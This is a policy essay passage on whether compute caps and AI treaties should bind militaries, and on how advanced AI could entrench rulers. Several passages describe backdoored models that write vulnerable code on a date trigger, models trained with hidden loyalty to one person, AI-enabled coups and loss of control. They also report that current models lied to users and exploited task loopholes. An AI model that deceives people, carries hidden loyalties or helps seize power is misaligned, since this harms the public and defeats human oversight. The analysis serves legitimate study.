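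With no federal statute on frontier models, several states passed their own laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares those of California, New York and Illinois, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 came first, and the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented it as a requirement for the largest AI companies in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

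SB 53 applies to a "person" who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so a developer doesn't have to count harm from a lawful military operation. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, so the Pentagon could override parts of the law through its contract terms.

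The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was even more explicit, defining "person" with a list of business forms that ended in "any other nongovernmental organization". New York later rewrote the act to follow California's more closely, and the new version also has a revenue test that a defence agency has no obvious way to meet.

The US Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government directly, so no state could close this gap by changing its definitions. States can generally apply their laws to federal contractors, as long as those laws don't single the contractors out.

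China's national rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also exclude most military work, though in a different way. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. A military laboratory that did not offer its model to the public would have no duties under them.

### The American measures of 2026

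In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, and the administration began deciding case by case which models companies could release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which calls this a "de facto" licensing system, reports that the administration had still not published its framework as of 13 October. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which models the framework covered, or whether it covered models that the government ordered for itself.

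The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, so it puts no obligation on a defence agency that trains its own model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the companies must hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. It is unclear whether those auditors will see classified work for the Pentagon.

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills before Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

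**FRONTIER Act.** Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan led this bill together in the summer, but Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier developer as an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The definitions neither include nor exclude government agencies. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) uses the phrase "any entity", which on its own could include the defence department.

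The rest of the July text makes that unlikely. It covers only models that are used or made available in interstate or foreign commerce, and a laboratory training a model for its own army is not obviously engaged in commerce. The heavier duties apply only to organizations that have gross revenue of more than $50 million over three years and spend at least $1 billion on AI development. An agency could easily meet the spending test, but its budget comes from Congress and isn't normally called revenue. The penalty for violations is a fine that the Attorney General can sue to collect, and it is hard to imagine the Attorney General suing the Pentagon. Representative Scott Franklin, who supported the bill, said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte that the bill focused only on the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models.

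The July text would, however, cover a company that trains a model for the Pentagon. It normally requires developers to publish a report on a model before releasing it. If a customer requires confidentiality for national security reasons, the developer can postpone publication but must send the report to the Commerce Department by the day it delivers the model. This is a practical answer to the secrecy argument, since the regulator can read the report while it is withheld from the public. The regulator would still learn less about military dangers than civilian ones, because the bill, like SB 53, excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

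Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of the administration's current practice. They don't discuss models trained by or for the defence department. Whether the bill covers those models could depend on what counts as a release. A contractor would need approval to hand a model to the Pentagon if that counts as a release. An agency that trains a model and keeps it might not need approval, because it may never release the model.

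The draft **SAFE AI Act** comes closest to a compute cap. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", of which compute is the most obvious. Government evaluators would also work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. This would help with a military contract, because testing would not have to wait for a commercial release. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

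The sponsors present the draft as a check on industry. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes duties for "frontier labs" and includes her objection that companies now write their own rules. Neither that statement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues settles whether the Commerce Department could limit a model that the Pentagon trained itself. If it could not, the Commerce Department could hold every company below a compute limit while the Pentagon trained models above it.

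Military contracts also complicate liability. The SAFE AI draft would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But American courts often protect a contractor that built military equipment to government-approved specifications, provided it warned of the dangers it knew about. The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such protections can shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have foreseen. It also contrasts AI with conventional weapons, whose production Pentagon staff oversee from inside contractors' factories.

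### The same training run by three developers

The three cases all involve a general-purpose model trained with slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In the first, a large company trains the model and sells it to the public. In the second, the same company trains it for a defence department and delivers it to nobody else. In the third, a defence agency trains it with its own staff and chips and never sells it. The department and the agency belong to an EU country in the European row and are American in the other rows.

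| Law or bill | Company selling to the public | Company under military contract | Defence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Disputed, because Article 2(3) excludes military systems but does not mention models | No duties |
| US order of 2023 (revoked 2025) | Report training, security measures and test results | Same | No duty to report the run; a separate memorandum governed use |
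| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model, report serious incidents | Same, unless a federal contract strictly conflicts; may redact for national security | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model, undergo audits, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Same, but may delay publishing the model report if the Commerce Department receives it | Probably no duties |
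| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before release | Unclear | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Accept government testing before use, and possibly limits on inputs | Unclear | Unclear |

The Council of Europe convention isn't in the table because none of its duties depend on the size of a training run.

The middle column also depends on which company gets the contract. Training the model would take about 70 million H100-hours if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, which would cost around $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A specialist defence firm could pay for that and stay far below the $1 billion in AI spending at which the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties begin. It would still have to report on the model and any serious incidents, but would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an annual audit.

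Under most of these rules, a government could also avoid the contractor's duties by doing the work itself. If the Pentagon bought the chips and hired the engineers, the training run would move from the middle column to the last one, even if the model were identical. At present, this would mean less paperwork and fewer Commerce Department officials reading about the model. If Congress gave a compute cap the same scope, the Pentagon could legally carry out a training run that its contractor could not.

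## The argument that a cap must bind governments too

People who propose a compute cap for safety reasons generally want it to bind governments as well as companies. Their argument has three premises:

1. Above some level of capability, nobody knows how to control an AI system reliably.
2. Whether control fails depends on the system and how its developer trained it. It makes no difference whether that developer is a company or an army.
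3. A failure would harm everyone, including people in countries that had nothing to do with the training run.

If all of this is true, a military training run above the cap is as dangerous as a commercial run of the same size, so exempting militaries defeats the purpose of the cap.

The danger doesn't have to be certain. Suppose that each project above the cap has a probability *p* of causing a global catastrophe, and that *n* governments exempt themselves. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

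1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 10%, the total risk is 10% with one exempt government, 19% with two and 41% with five. The formula assumes that the projects fail independently. If they all relied on the same flawed methods, they would tend to fail together, and each extra project would add less risk. But if one great power claims an exemption, other powers will want one too, so supporters of the exemption have to defend the risk from several military programmes.

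### From Yudkowsky's essay to Miotti's treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in a March 2023 essay for TIME magazine that a ban on large AI training runs should have no exceptions, "including governments and militaries". An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky thought that was far too short and wanted the ban to be indefinite and worldwide, with a compute ceiling that would fall as methods improved.

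Yudkowsky's argument that a cap must bind governments too follows from his view that if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, everyone will die. He also argued that if the United States stopped first, it would need to show China that it wasn't seeking an advantage, and an exemption for the Pentagon would suggest that it was. The one exception he considered was for AI, whoever owned it, that was trained only on problems in biology, without text from the internet, and never to the point where it could talk or plan. He would have dropped even that exception if it complicated the ban.

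Andrea Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, put a similar rule into legal language later that year. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, each country "undertakes to prohibit the civilian or military development" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban also covers possessing and using them, so governments would have had to give up large models that already existed, such as GPT-4. Miotti's version is therefore fairer to latecomers than the MIRI draft, but the leading countries would have to give up much more.

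The proposal is weaker on enforcement. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate later over outside inspections and an agency to carry them out. The ban could therefore cover a military well before anyone could check its compliance.

Miotti's more recent articles rely on national self-interest. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country benefits if anyone, itself included, builds a technology that could overpower every government's security forces. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, agrees in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI. Browne contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which cannot copy themselves, improve themselves or resist being shut down. Governments want nuclear weapons partly because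 they can decide when to use them, but a military that owns a superintelligence has no such choice if nobody can control it.

This is persuasive if disaster is nearly certain. But a government that puts the risk at 10%, and expects a decisive advantage over its rivals the other 90% of the time, may well think going ahead is in its interest. And if it were wrong, most of the harm would fall on people in other countries. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so an American government that counted only its own citizens would ignore about 96% of the deaths. The case for a binding rule is stronger if Miotti and Browne are partly wrong about governments' interests. If every government understood that it had nothing to gain, an exemption would do little harm, because nobody would use it.

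The more recent campaign also differs in what it would ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Miotti and Browne now call for a ban on superintelligence and that lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed bills with the same aim. A military laboratory could claim that its newest model fell short of superintelligence, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this, whereas a limit in FLOP would be harder to dispute.

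### What the MIRI draft requires of governments

Scher and colleagues use both approaches. Article I of their draft bans developing superintelligence by any means, and Article IV commits countries neither to conduct nor to permit training runs above the compute limits. Both commitments are necessary, because a country that promised only not to conduct the runs could still let its companies do so. Its lawyers might also argue that a promise not to permit runs doesn't cover the government's own, since a government doesn't need its own permission.

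The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody could safely test for. It therefore presumes that any AI development that breaks the limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence. A defence ministry caught training an oversized model couldn't defend itself by saying that the model was only for translating documents or planning supply routes.

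Some military laboratories might find the rules on smaller runs harder to accept than the ban. Before starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government would have to show all its training code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's international staff. The staff would inspect the data under supervision and couldn't take copies, but they could refuse the run if they weren't shown enough. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve the run, so an American intelligence agency that wanted to train a modest model on intercepted messages would need China's consent.

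The agency could avoid this by staying below 10²² FLOP. By the usual formula, that is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. It could also keep using an older and larger model.

### Whether the United States and China would be exempt in practice

An Executive Council governs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The Council also appoints and can dismiss the Director-General, who heads the technical body.

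Even with this much power, the United States and China might struggle to exempt their military projects through the most obvious route, a carve-out for supervised runs above the limit. The technical body can approve such a run for any activity that the Director-General considers safe, and the activity doesn't have to be civilian. But China could veto an American military project, and the technical body would have to give China everything it learned about the project, so the Pentagon might prefer to have no carve-out at all.

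If they agreed, Washington and Beijing could rewrite Article IV so that they alone were allowed to train above the limit. The Council can amend the treaty by consensus, and amendments take effect without a vote by the other members, who can only make recommendations. The nuclear powers can't rewrite the Non-Proliferation Treaty this way, because an amendment needs the support of a majority of all members and binds only those that ratify it.

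As drafted, the consensus rule also protects each of them from the other. The Council decides whether a country has broken the agreement, and the draft doesn't say that an accused member must step aside, so it seems that either could block a finding against itself or an inspection of a suspected site on its territory. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and the accused country has no vote.

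However, a veto wouldn't prevent retaliation. Article XII allows any member with credible evidence of a serious violation to respond without the Council's prior approval, with anything from sanctions to military action. China could act against a secret American project even if the United States had blocked the official finding. Brazil or Kenya would have the same legal right but little ability to use it.

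Scher and colleagues defend the two-member Council because it reflects who leads in AI and requires few countries to agree on a decision. They expect the Council might admit other powerful states. Each new member would also have a veto, which would make a private deal harder but would make it harder to lower the limit quickly when training methods improve.

A joint exemption is less likely than a unilateral one, because two rivals would have to want it at the same time. It would also be no safer, because by the reasoning behind the cap, China's consent would not make an American model controllable.

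### The right to withdraw

A treaty binds a country only while it remains a member, and most arms-control treaties let members leave. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a country to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The country must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. Others can dispute those reasons, but the country makes the decision itself, so a withdrawal clause works somewhat like a national-security exclusion with a waiting period.

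North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 but suspended the decision a day before it would have taken effect. It left in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that many members don't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Neither their objections nor the UN sanctions that followed the test stopped the programme. Leading powers use withdrawal clauses too. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited.

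Both Miotti and the MIRI team copy the wording about extraordinary events almost exactly. The notice periods vary:

| Treaty or proposal | Notice required | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea in 1993 (suspended) and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States left in 2002 |
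| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | None |
| Miotti's 2023 draft | 6 months | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months, and the country gives up its large chip clusters | Proposal |
| Finke | 4 months | Proposal |

Notice alone wouldn't delay a well-equipped country for long. With 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, a country could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI limit, about a month after it left. Scher and colleagues therefore require a departing country to hand over its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable.

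The other members might be able to force this on a small country. For the United States it would mean dismantling most of its AI industry under the supervision of a Council that includes China, and it is hard to imagine any president agreeing. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice and mention stronger ones they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their approval. Governments could also put important data centres in third countries that could seize them.

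Finke prefers a short notice period in case a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to catch up with the leading members. The fastest frontier data centre so far was built in about four months, so members would need to be free of the treaty within that time to stay ahead. This is a realistic account of how governments might think. But if the argument for binding governments is right, a member that leaves to stay ahead only adds a second dangerous project to the first, and it would do better to help stop the outsider.

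If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, members usually can't leave an agreement that has no such clause unless all the others consent. Omitting the clause would make the promise firmer, but governments might then refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. Finke thinks that without a way to shut down one another's chips, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

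### Using force against violators

The most controversial part of Yudkowsky's essay was its proposal for dealing with countries that refuse to comply. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had never joined the agreement, and that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

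Critics objected that a nuclear power would never give in to such a threat. In their view, a government that received an ultimatum would expect more ultimatums if it complied, so it would hide its data centres and speed up its research. The allies would then have to back down or risk a nuclear war, having done nothing to reduce the danger from AI. Some critics also thought it wrong to bomb a country for breaking a rule it had never accepted.

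Some readers thought the essay called for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied that it did not and that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first should stay. His proposal was to destroy the data centre by conventional means, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He also argued that countries should announce in advance what they would fight over, because both world wars began partly through a lack of such clarity. He conceded that attacking a country outside the treaty would be extraordinary, though not unprecedented, since Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981.

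How reasonable it is to risk nuclear war to destroy a data centre depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose the data centre has a 10% chance of causing the deaths of all 8.2 billion people alive, an expected loss of 820 million lives. If bombing it has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 5 billion, the expected loss is 500 million, so the strike looks justified. If the chance of extinction is 1%, the expected loss from the data centre falls to 82 million and the strike looks terrible. Even at 10%, a strike that only halved the danger, because the owner rebuilt underground, would save an expected 410 million lives and lose 500 million. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is close to certain, which explains much of the disagreement. People who also count the lives of future generations will put more weight on preventing extinction.

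The MIRI draft keeps force as a last resort, but a country that attacks must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not use the attack as a pretext for conquest or regime change, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. Members also agree in advance not to treat a proper strike as aggression, but a treaty can't impose that agreement on countries that haven't joined. Many international lawyers would also reject the draft's claim that self-defence covers a strike on a data centre that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

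Miotti mentions only export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against countries that stay out. So someone can reject Yudkowsky's position on airstrikes and still think that a cap should apply to armies, though a determined great power could ignore the cap more easily.

### How strong the evidence of danger is

The claim that nobody can control sufficiently capable AI rests largely on expert judgement. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Scher and colleagues cite lower figures, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Nobody has a track record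 of predicting this sort of event, so the figures show little beyond the fact that many informed people are worried.

Some more direct evidence comes from existing models. Developers don't program a model's behaviour line by line and can't fully explain it afterwards. Scher and colleagues point out that users could still get the models of 2025 to produce forbidden material, and that the models sometimes lied to users or exploited loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. These failures show that current methods are unreliable, but not whether a much more capable model would try to take control or whether its developers could stop it.

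A government could also object that the MIRI limit is far below the level at which anyone expects to lose control. Dozens of existing models exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and none has caused a global catastrophe. A single military run at five times the limit would probably be harmless, at least with 2025 methods. Strictly, the argument supports binding governments only at the level where control fails, and nobody knows what that level is. To defend the lower limit, supporters have to add that an exempt military would have no obvious place to stop. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how governments behave, and a government could answer it by accepting a higher limit of its own.

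### Whether governments would be more careful than companies

Defenders of an exemption can argue that it matters who trains the model. A defence laboratory has vetted staff, guarded buildings and networks cut off from the internet, and it doesn't have to release a product before a competitor does. Armed forces also have decades of experience with weapons that could kill millions.

Tight security would help most against theft, which could put a model in the hands of people who take no precautions. But guards and vetting don't make a model do what its developers intended. Isolation helps only while it lasts, and a military that had spent billions on a model would want to use it for intelligence, hacking and planning. Those uses would give a model that didn't work as intended more opportunities to do harm than most office work would.

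Government networks may not be very secure either. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. This makes it harder to assume that a secret government laboratory could keep out thieves or contain a capable model, though it doesn't prove that companies are better protected.

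Browne recalls that before the first nuclear test, in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found this extremely unlikely, and went ahead. The military project responded carefully, but a small group decided in secret on behalf of everybody on Earth. The scientists also had a physical theory with which to calculate the risk, and nothing comparable exists for superintelligence.

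Other military programmes had worse accidents. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo nuclear test was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they misunderstood how one of the materials would react. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had already joined the treaty banning biological weapons, but its officials blamed contaminated meat and hid the real cause for years. This suggests that government laboratories exempt from a cap might not report near-disasters in AI.

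Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation opposes a ban on superintelligence, but he doesn't trust governments to build it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ball argues that nobody can prove superintelligence is safe without building it, so a ban would eventually require an official place to build it. That would probably give control to a group of governments, which already have armies and police. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

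Even if governments were more cautious than companies, that advantage could disappear if many of them ran their own AI projects. If a military project had a 3.3% chance of causing a catastrophe and a commercial one had a 10% chance, three military projects would together be about as dangerous as one commercial project. The military projects might also compete with one another, and fear of losing a war may lead a defence ministry to cut more corners than a company would to keep its customers.

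### What changes if alignment is solvable

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If researchers solved it cheaply and other developers could use the solution, the safety argument for binding governments to a compute cap would fail. The safety argument for binding companies would also fail, at least where it concerns loss of control.

If alignment is possible but slow and expensive, a patient government with a large budget might manage it, while companies in a race would not. This is probably the best safety argument for exempting governments from the cap, because it gives a reason to treat them differently from companies. It only works if the government really does go slowly and outsiders can tell that its methods have succeeded.

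Some researchers hope to use AI to speed up alignment research, which would make a long ban unnecessary. Scher and colleagues think this might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now, but they wouldn't count on it. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may already be too dangerous to rely on. Scher and colleagues would lift the ban only after alignment researchers had built up years of successful results and agreed that their methods worked.

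It would be difficult to write that into a treaty. Finke considers leaving the decision to a council of experts, but governments might disagree with the council or resent its power. A standard test would be clearer but might give false confidence. Finke describes one set of safeguards against misuse that was tested for about 3,000 hours without any tester getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Finke recommends that governments first adopt a cap for five years and set up an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing it. If they couldn't agree on those conditions within the five years, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end.

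Success would also remove Browne's reason for thinking that no government should want a superintelligence. An army has little use for a system that ignores orders, but one that obeyed every order would be extremely valuable to whoever gave them.

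## How sole control of advanced AI could entrench a ruler

An AI system that obeyed every order would be valuable to a ruler mainly because people don't always obey. Every government so far has needed soldiers and police to enforce its decisions, officials to administer them and workers to pay for them. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly, leak documents or change sides. If AI could do their jobs, a ruler would have much less reason to care whether they agreed.

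In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided confrontation, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the vote partly to citizens' resistance and partly to the half-hearted way soldiers and police had carried out their orders.

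An order can still be carried out after someone refuses it. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the army cleared the square, killing hundreds of people or more. One person's refusal stops a ruler only if replacements are hard to find, and AI could supply replacements limited only by the number of chips and machines available to run them.

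There is less evidence that rulers also depend on workers. The nearest comparison is with oil states, whose governments can fund themselves from exports and need little from taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such general effect.

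### How many people a ruler has to satisfy

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out selectorate theory, which quantifies this dependence. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. This coalition is roughly half of the voters in a democracy, but it may be a few thousand officers and officials in a one-party state.

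A ruler stays in power by giving the coalition more than a challenger could credibly promise. The ruler can spend government money on public goods, which benefit everybody, or on private rewards for coalition members alone. Suppose a country has 10 million adults and its government has $1 billion to spend. Spending it on new clinics would give each adult a benefit worth $250, while paying it to the coalition in cash would give each member $1 billion divided by *W*, the number of members.

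| Whose support the ruler needs | *W* | Cash per member | Value of clinics per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the voters | 5,000,000 | $200 | $250 |
| Soldiers, police and party officials | 200,000 | $5,000 | $250 |
| Commanders and engineers of an automated force | 200 | $5 million | $250 |

The ruler who needs the support of half the voters builds the clinics. Once the coalition falls below 4 million people, cash keeps its support better. With a coalition of 200, the ruler could give each member $50,000, ten times what the soldiers and officials got, and keep 99% of the money.

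Members of a small coalition also have more to lose by changing sides, because a new ruler may not need them. Suppose every coalition comes from a selectorate of 1 million party members, and a defector has the same chance as any other member of getting a place in the new ruler's coalition. That chance is 20% for a coalition of 200,000 and 0.02% for a coalition of 200.

That assumption is doubtful for an automated force, since a new ruler would still want the engineers who knew how to run it. Two hundred people can also conspire more easily than 200,000, and whoever controls the machines can turn them on the ruler. Military juntas depend on few people and have had many coups. Automation would therefore free a ruler from the public more than from the ruler's inner circle.

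The statistical support for the theory is disputed too. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the original results disappear once the analysis properly accounts for how democratic a country is. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors ran new tests and reported that coalition size still mattered.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the argument to AI in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), citing the theory's founding book. They point out that even dictators rely on supporters who can abandon them, and that a dictator whose army and police were completely loyal drones and robots would no longer need such supporters.

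### How a small group could use AI to take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power illegitimately. It considers heads of government and military officers, as well as the heads of AI companies.

Their most straightforward worry is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. If a president can replace officers and civil servants with AI systems that answer only to the president, the legal limits on the office may still exist, but nobody is left inside the government to insist on them. This could happen without technical deception, through ordinary decisions about who instructs a system and whether anyone else can overrule them.

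A developer might also train a model to secretly serve one person while behaving normally in tests and daily use. If that model helped build later ones, it could pass this loyalty on, and a ministry or army could adopt those models without knowing about it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. But a fixed response to a date is much simpler than a loyalty that could guide a model through a political crisis its developer never foresaw.

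Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. This could give them the equivalent of an enormous expert staff for strategy, weapons research, hacking and persuasion, while the courts, journalists and rival politicians who might oppose them had weaker systems. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain how such a lead might grow. If the leading organisation uses its best AI to automate AI research, it gets better AI sooner and can extend its lead.

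*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes several remedies, including rules against models helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the strongest systems. Militaries would also buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could subvert the whole force. Most of these remedies depend on someone outside the group seeking power having enough access to notice a problem and enough authority to act on it.

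### Sudden seizure and gradual erosion

A president can take power suddenly, as Peru's elected president, Alberto Fujimori, did in April 1992 when he closed Congress and suspended the courts with the army's support. An elected leader can also remove checks on their power over several years, in steps that are each legal or close to it. In Venezuela in 2004, allies of President Hugo Chávez enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters.

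A sudden seizure of power depends on force, so using AI for one would require systems that can do what Fujimori's soldiers did, and probably a large advantage over anyone who resists. Gradual erosion requires much less. A government could replace tax inspectors, prosecutors' staff and records officers with AI and defend each change as a way to save money, which might be true. But the changes would also remove any inspector who would have objected to auditing only the opposition.

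Erosion may also make a later seizure of power easier, because a president who has already automated the ministries needs fewer people to cooperate with it. Stix and colleagues warn that AI used only inside the organisation that built it could lead to "gradual or abrupt disruption of democratic institutions".

A cap on training compute with no exemptions would do more to prevent a seizure of power that relied on far stronger AI than to prevent a slow erosion of checks on power using AI that everyone already has. Existing models may already be good enough to replace many officials, and a cap doesn't limit how many copies of them a government runs.

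### What has ended dictatorships in the past

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* on how long a totalitarian regime might last, and published extracts on Econlib (2005). He observed that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived, and asked whether such regimes are inherently so or whether this was a lucky accident.

Caplan thought succession was the chief weakness of totalitarian regimes, because a founder's successors must be as committed as the founder. While freer countries exist, a regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders learn may weaken their faith in the system. The greatest dangers are therefore technology that solves the succession problem and movement toward a world government, which would leave no outside world to learn from.

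Caplan later applied this to the Soviet Union on Econlib (2010), arguing that Mikhail Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power" and that Stalin would have stayed in power by killing a few million people. Nobody can test that claim, and it leaves out the failing economy and the independence movements in the Soviet republics. Spain is a clearer example. Francisco Franco chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969, and after Franco died in 1975, the new king helped replace the dictatorship with a democracy.

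*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, lists war and internal resistance, along with succession, as the forces that have ended totalitarian regimes. Internal resistance can come from the public or from defectors within the regime, and AI would affect the two differently.

| Cause of collapse | Example | What AI might change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
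| Succession | Spain after Franco's death | An AI system could go on enforcing a dead ruler's instructions | Heirs or commanders could change the instructions |
| Defection | In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup in Moscow failed | Automated forces would follow orders that people might refuse | People who build, repair and update the systems could still refuse |
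| Revolt | Romania in 1989 | Surveillance could identify organisers early, for which there is some evidence from China | Strikes, for as long as the economy needs human workers |
| Foreign rivals | Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979 | A large military lead could defeat or deter them | Rivals with comparable AI or with nuclear weapons |

These causes often work together. In Romania, crowds filled the streets of Bucharest, but Nicolae Ceaușescu fell when the army changed sides. An automated army would therefore weaken the threat from revolt as well as from defection. It wouldn't necessarily prevent a succession struggle, because a ruler's children could still fight over who inherits control of it.

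80,000 Hours also points out that new technology could help people share information and organise resistance. Whether it does so under a dictatorship depends partly on who has the better systems, and a ruler with exclusive access to advanced AI would have them.

### How AI might make a regime last

Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the strongest claim about permanence in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would allow an institution to preserve detailed goals and competently pursue them for millions of years, and possibly trillions.

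The argument starts from the fact that computers can copy information exactly. A ruler's goals could be stored digitally, for instance in an AI system trained to understand them. An institution serving those goals would keep many copies, compare them regularly and correct any that had changed. AI systems would do the institution's work and monitor one another for drift. The institution would also need enough power that no rival could destroy it.

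Even a few copies make accidental change unlikely. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, independently of the others, and the majority version wins. With three copies, the chance that at least two fail is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. This works against random faults, but not against an engineer who can alter every copy at once, or a flaw that they all share.

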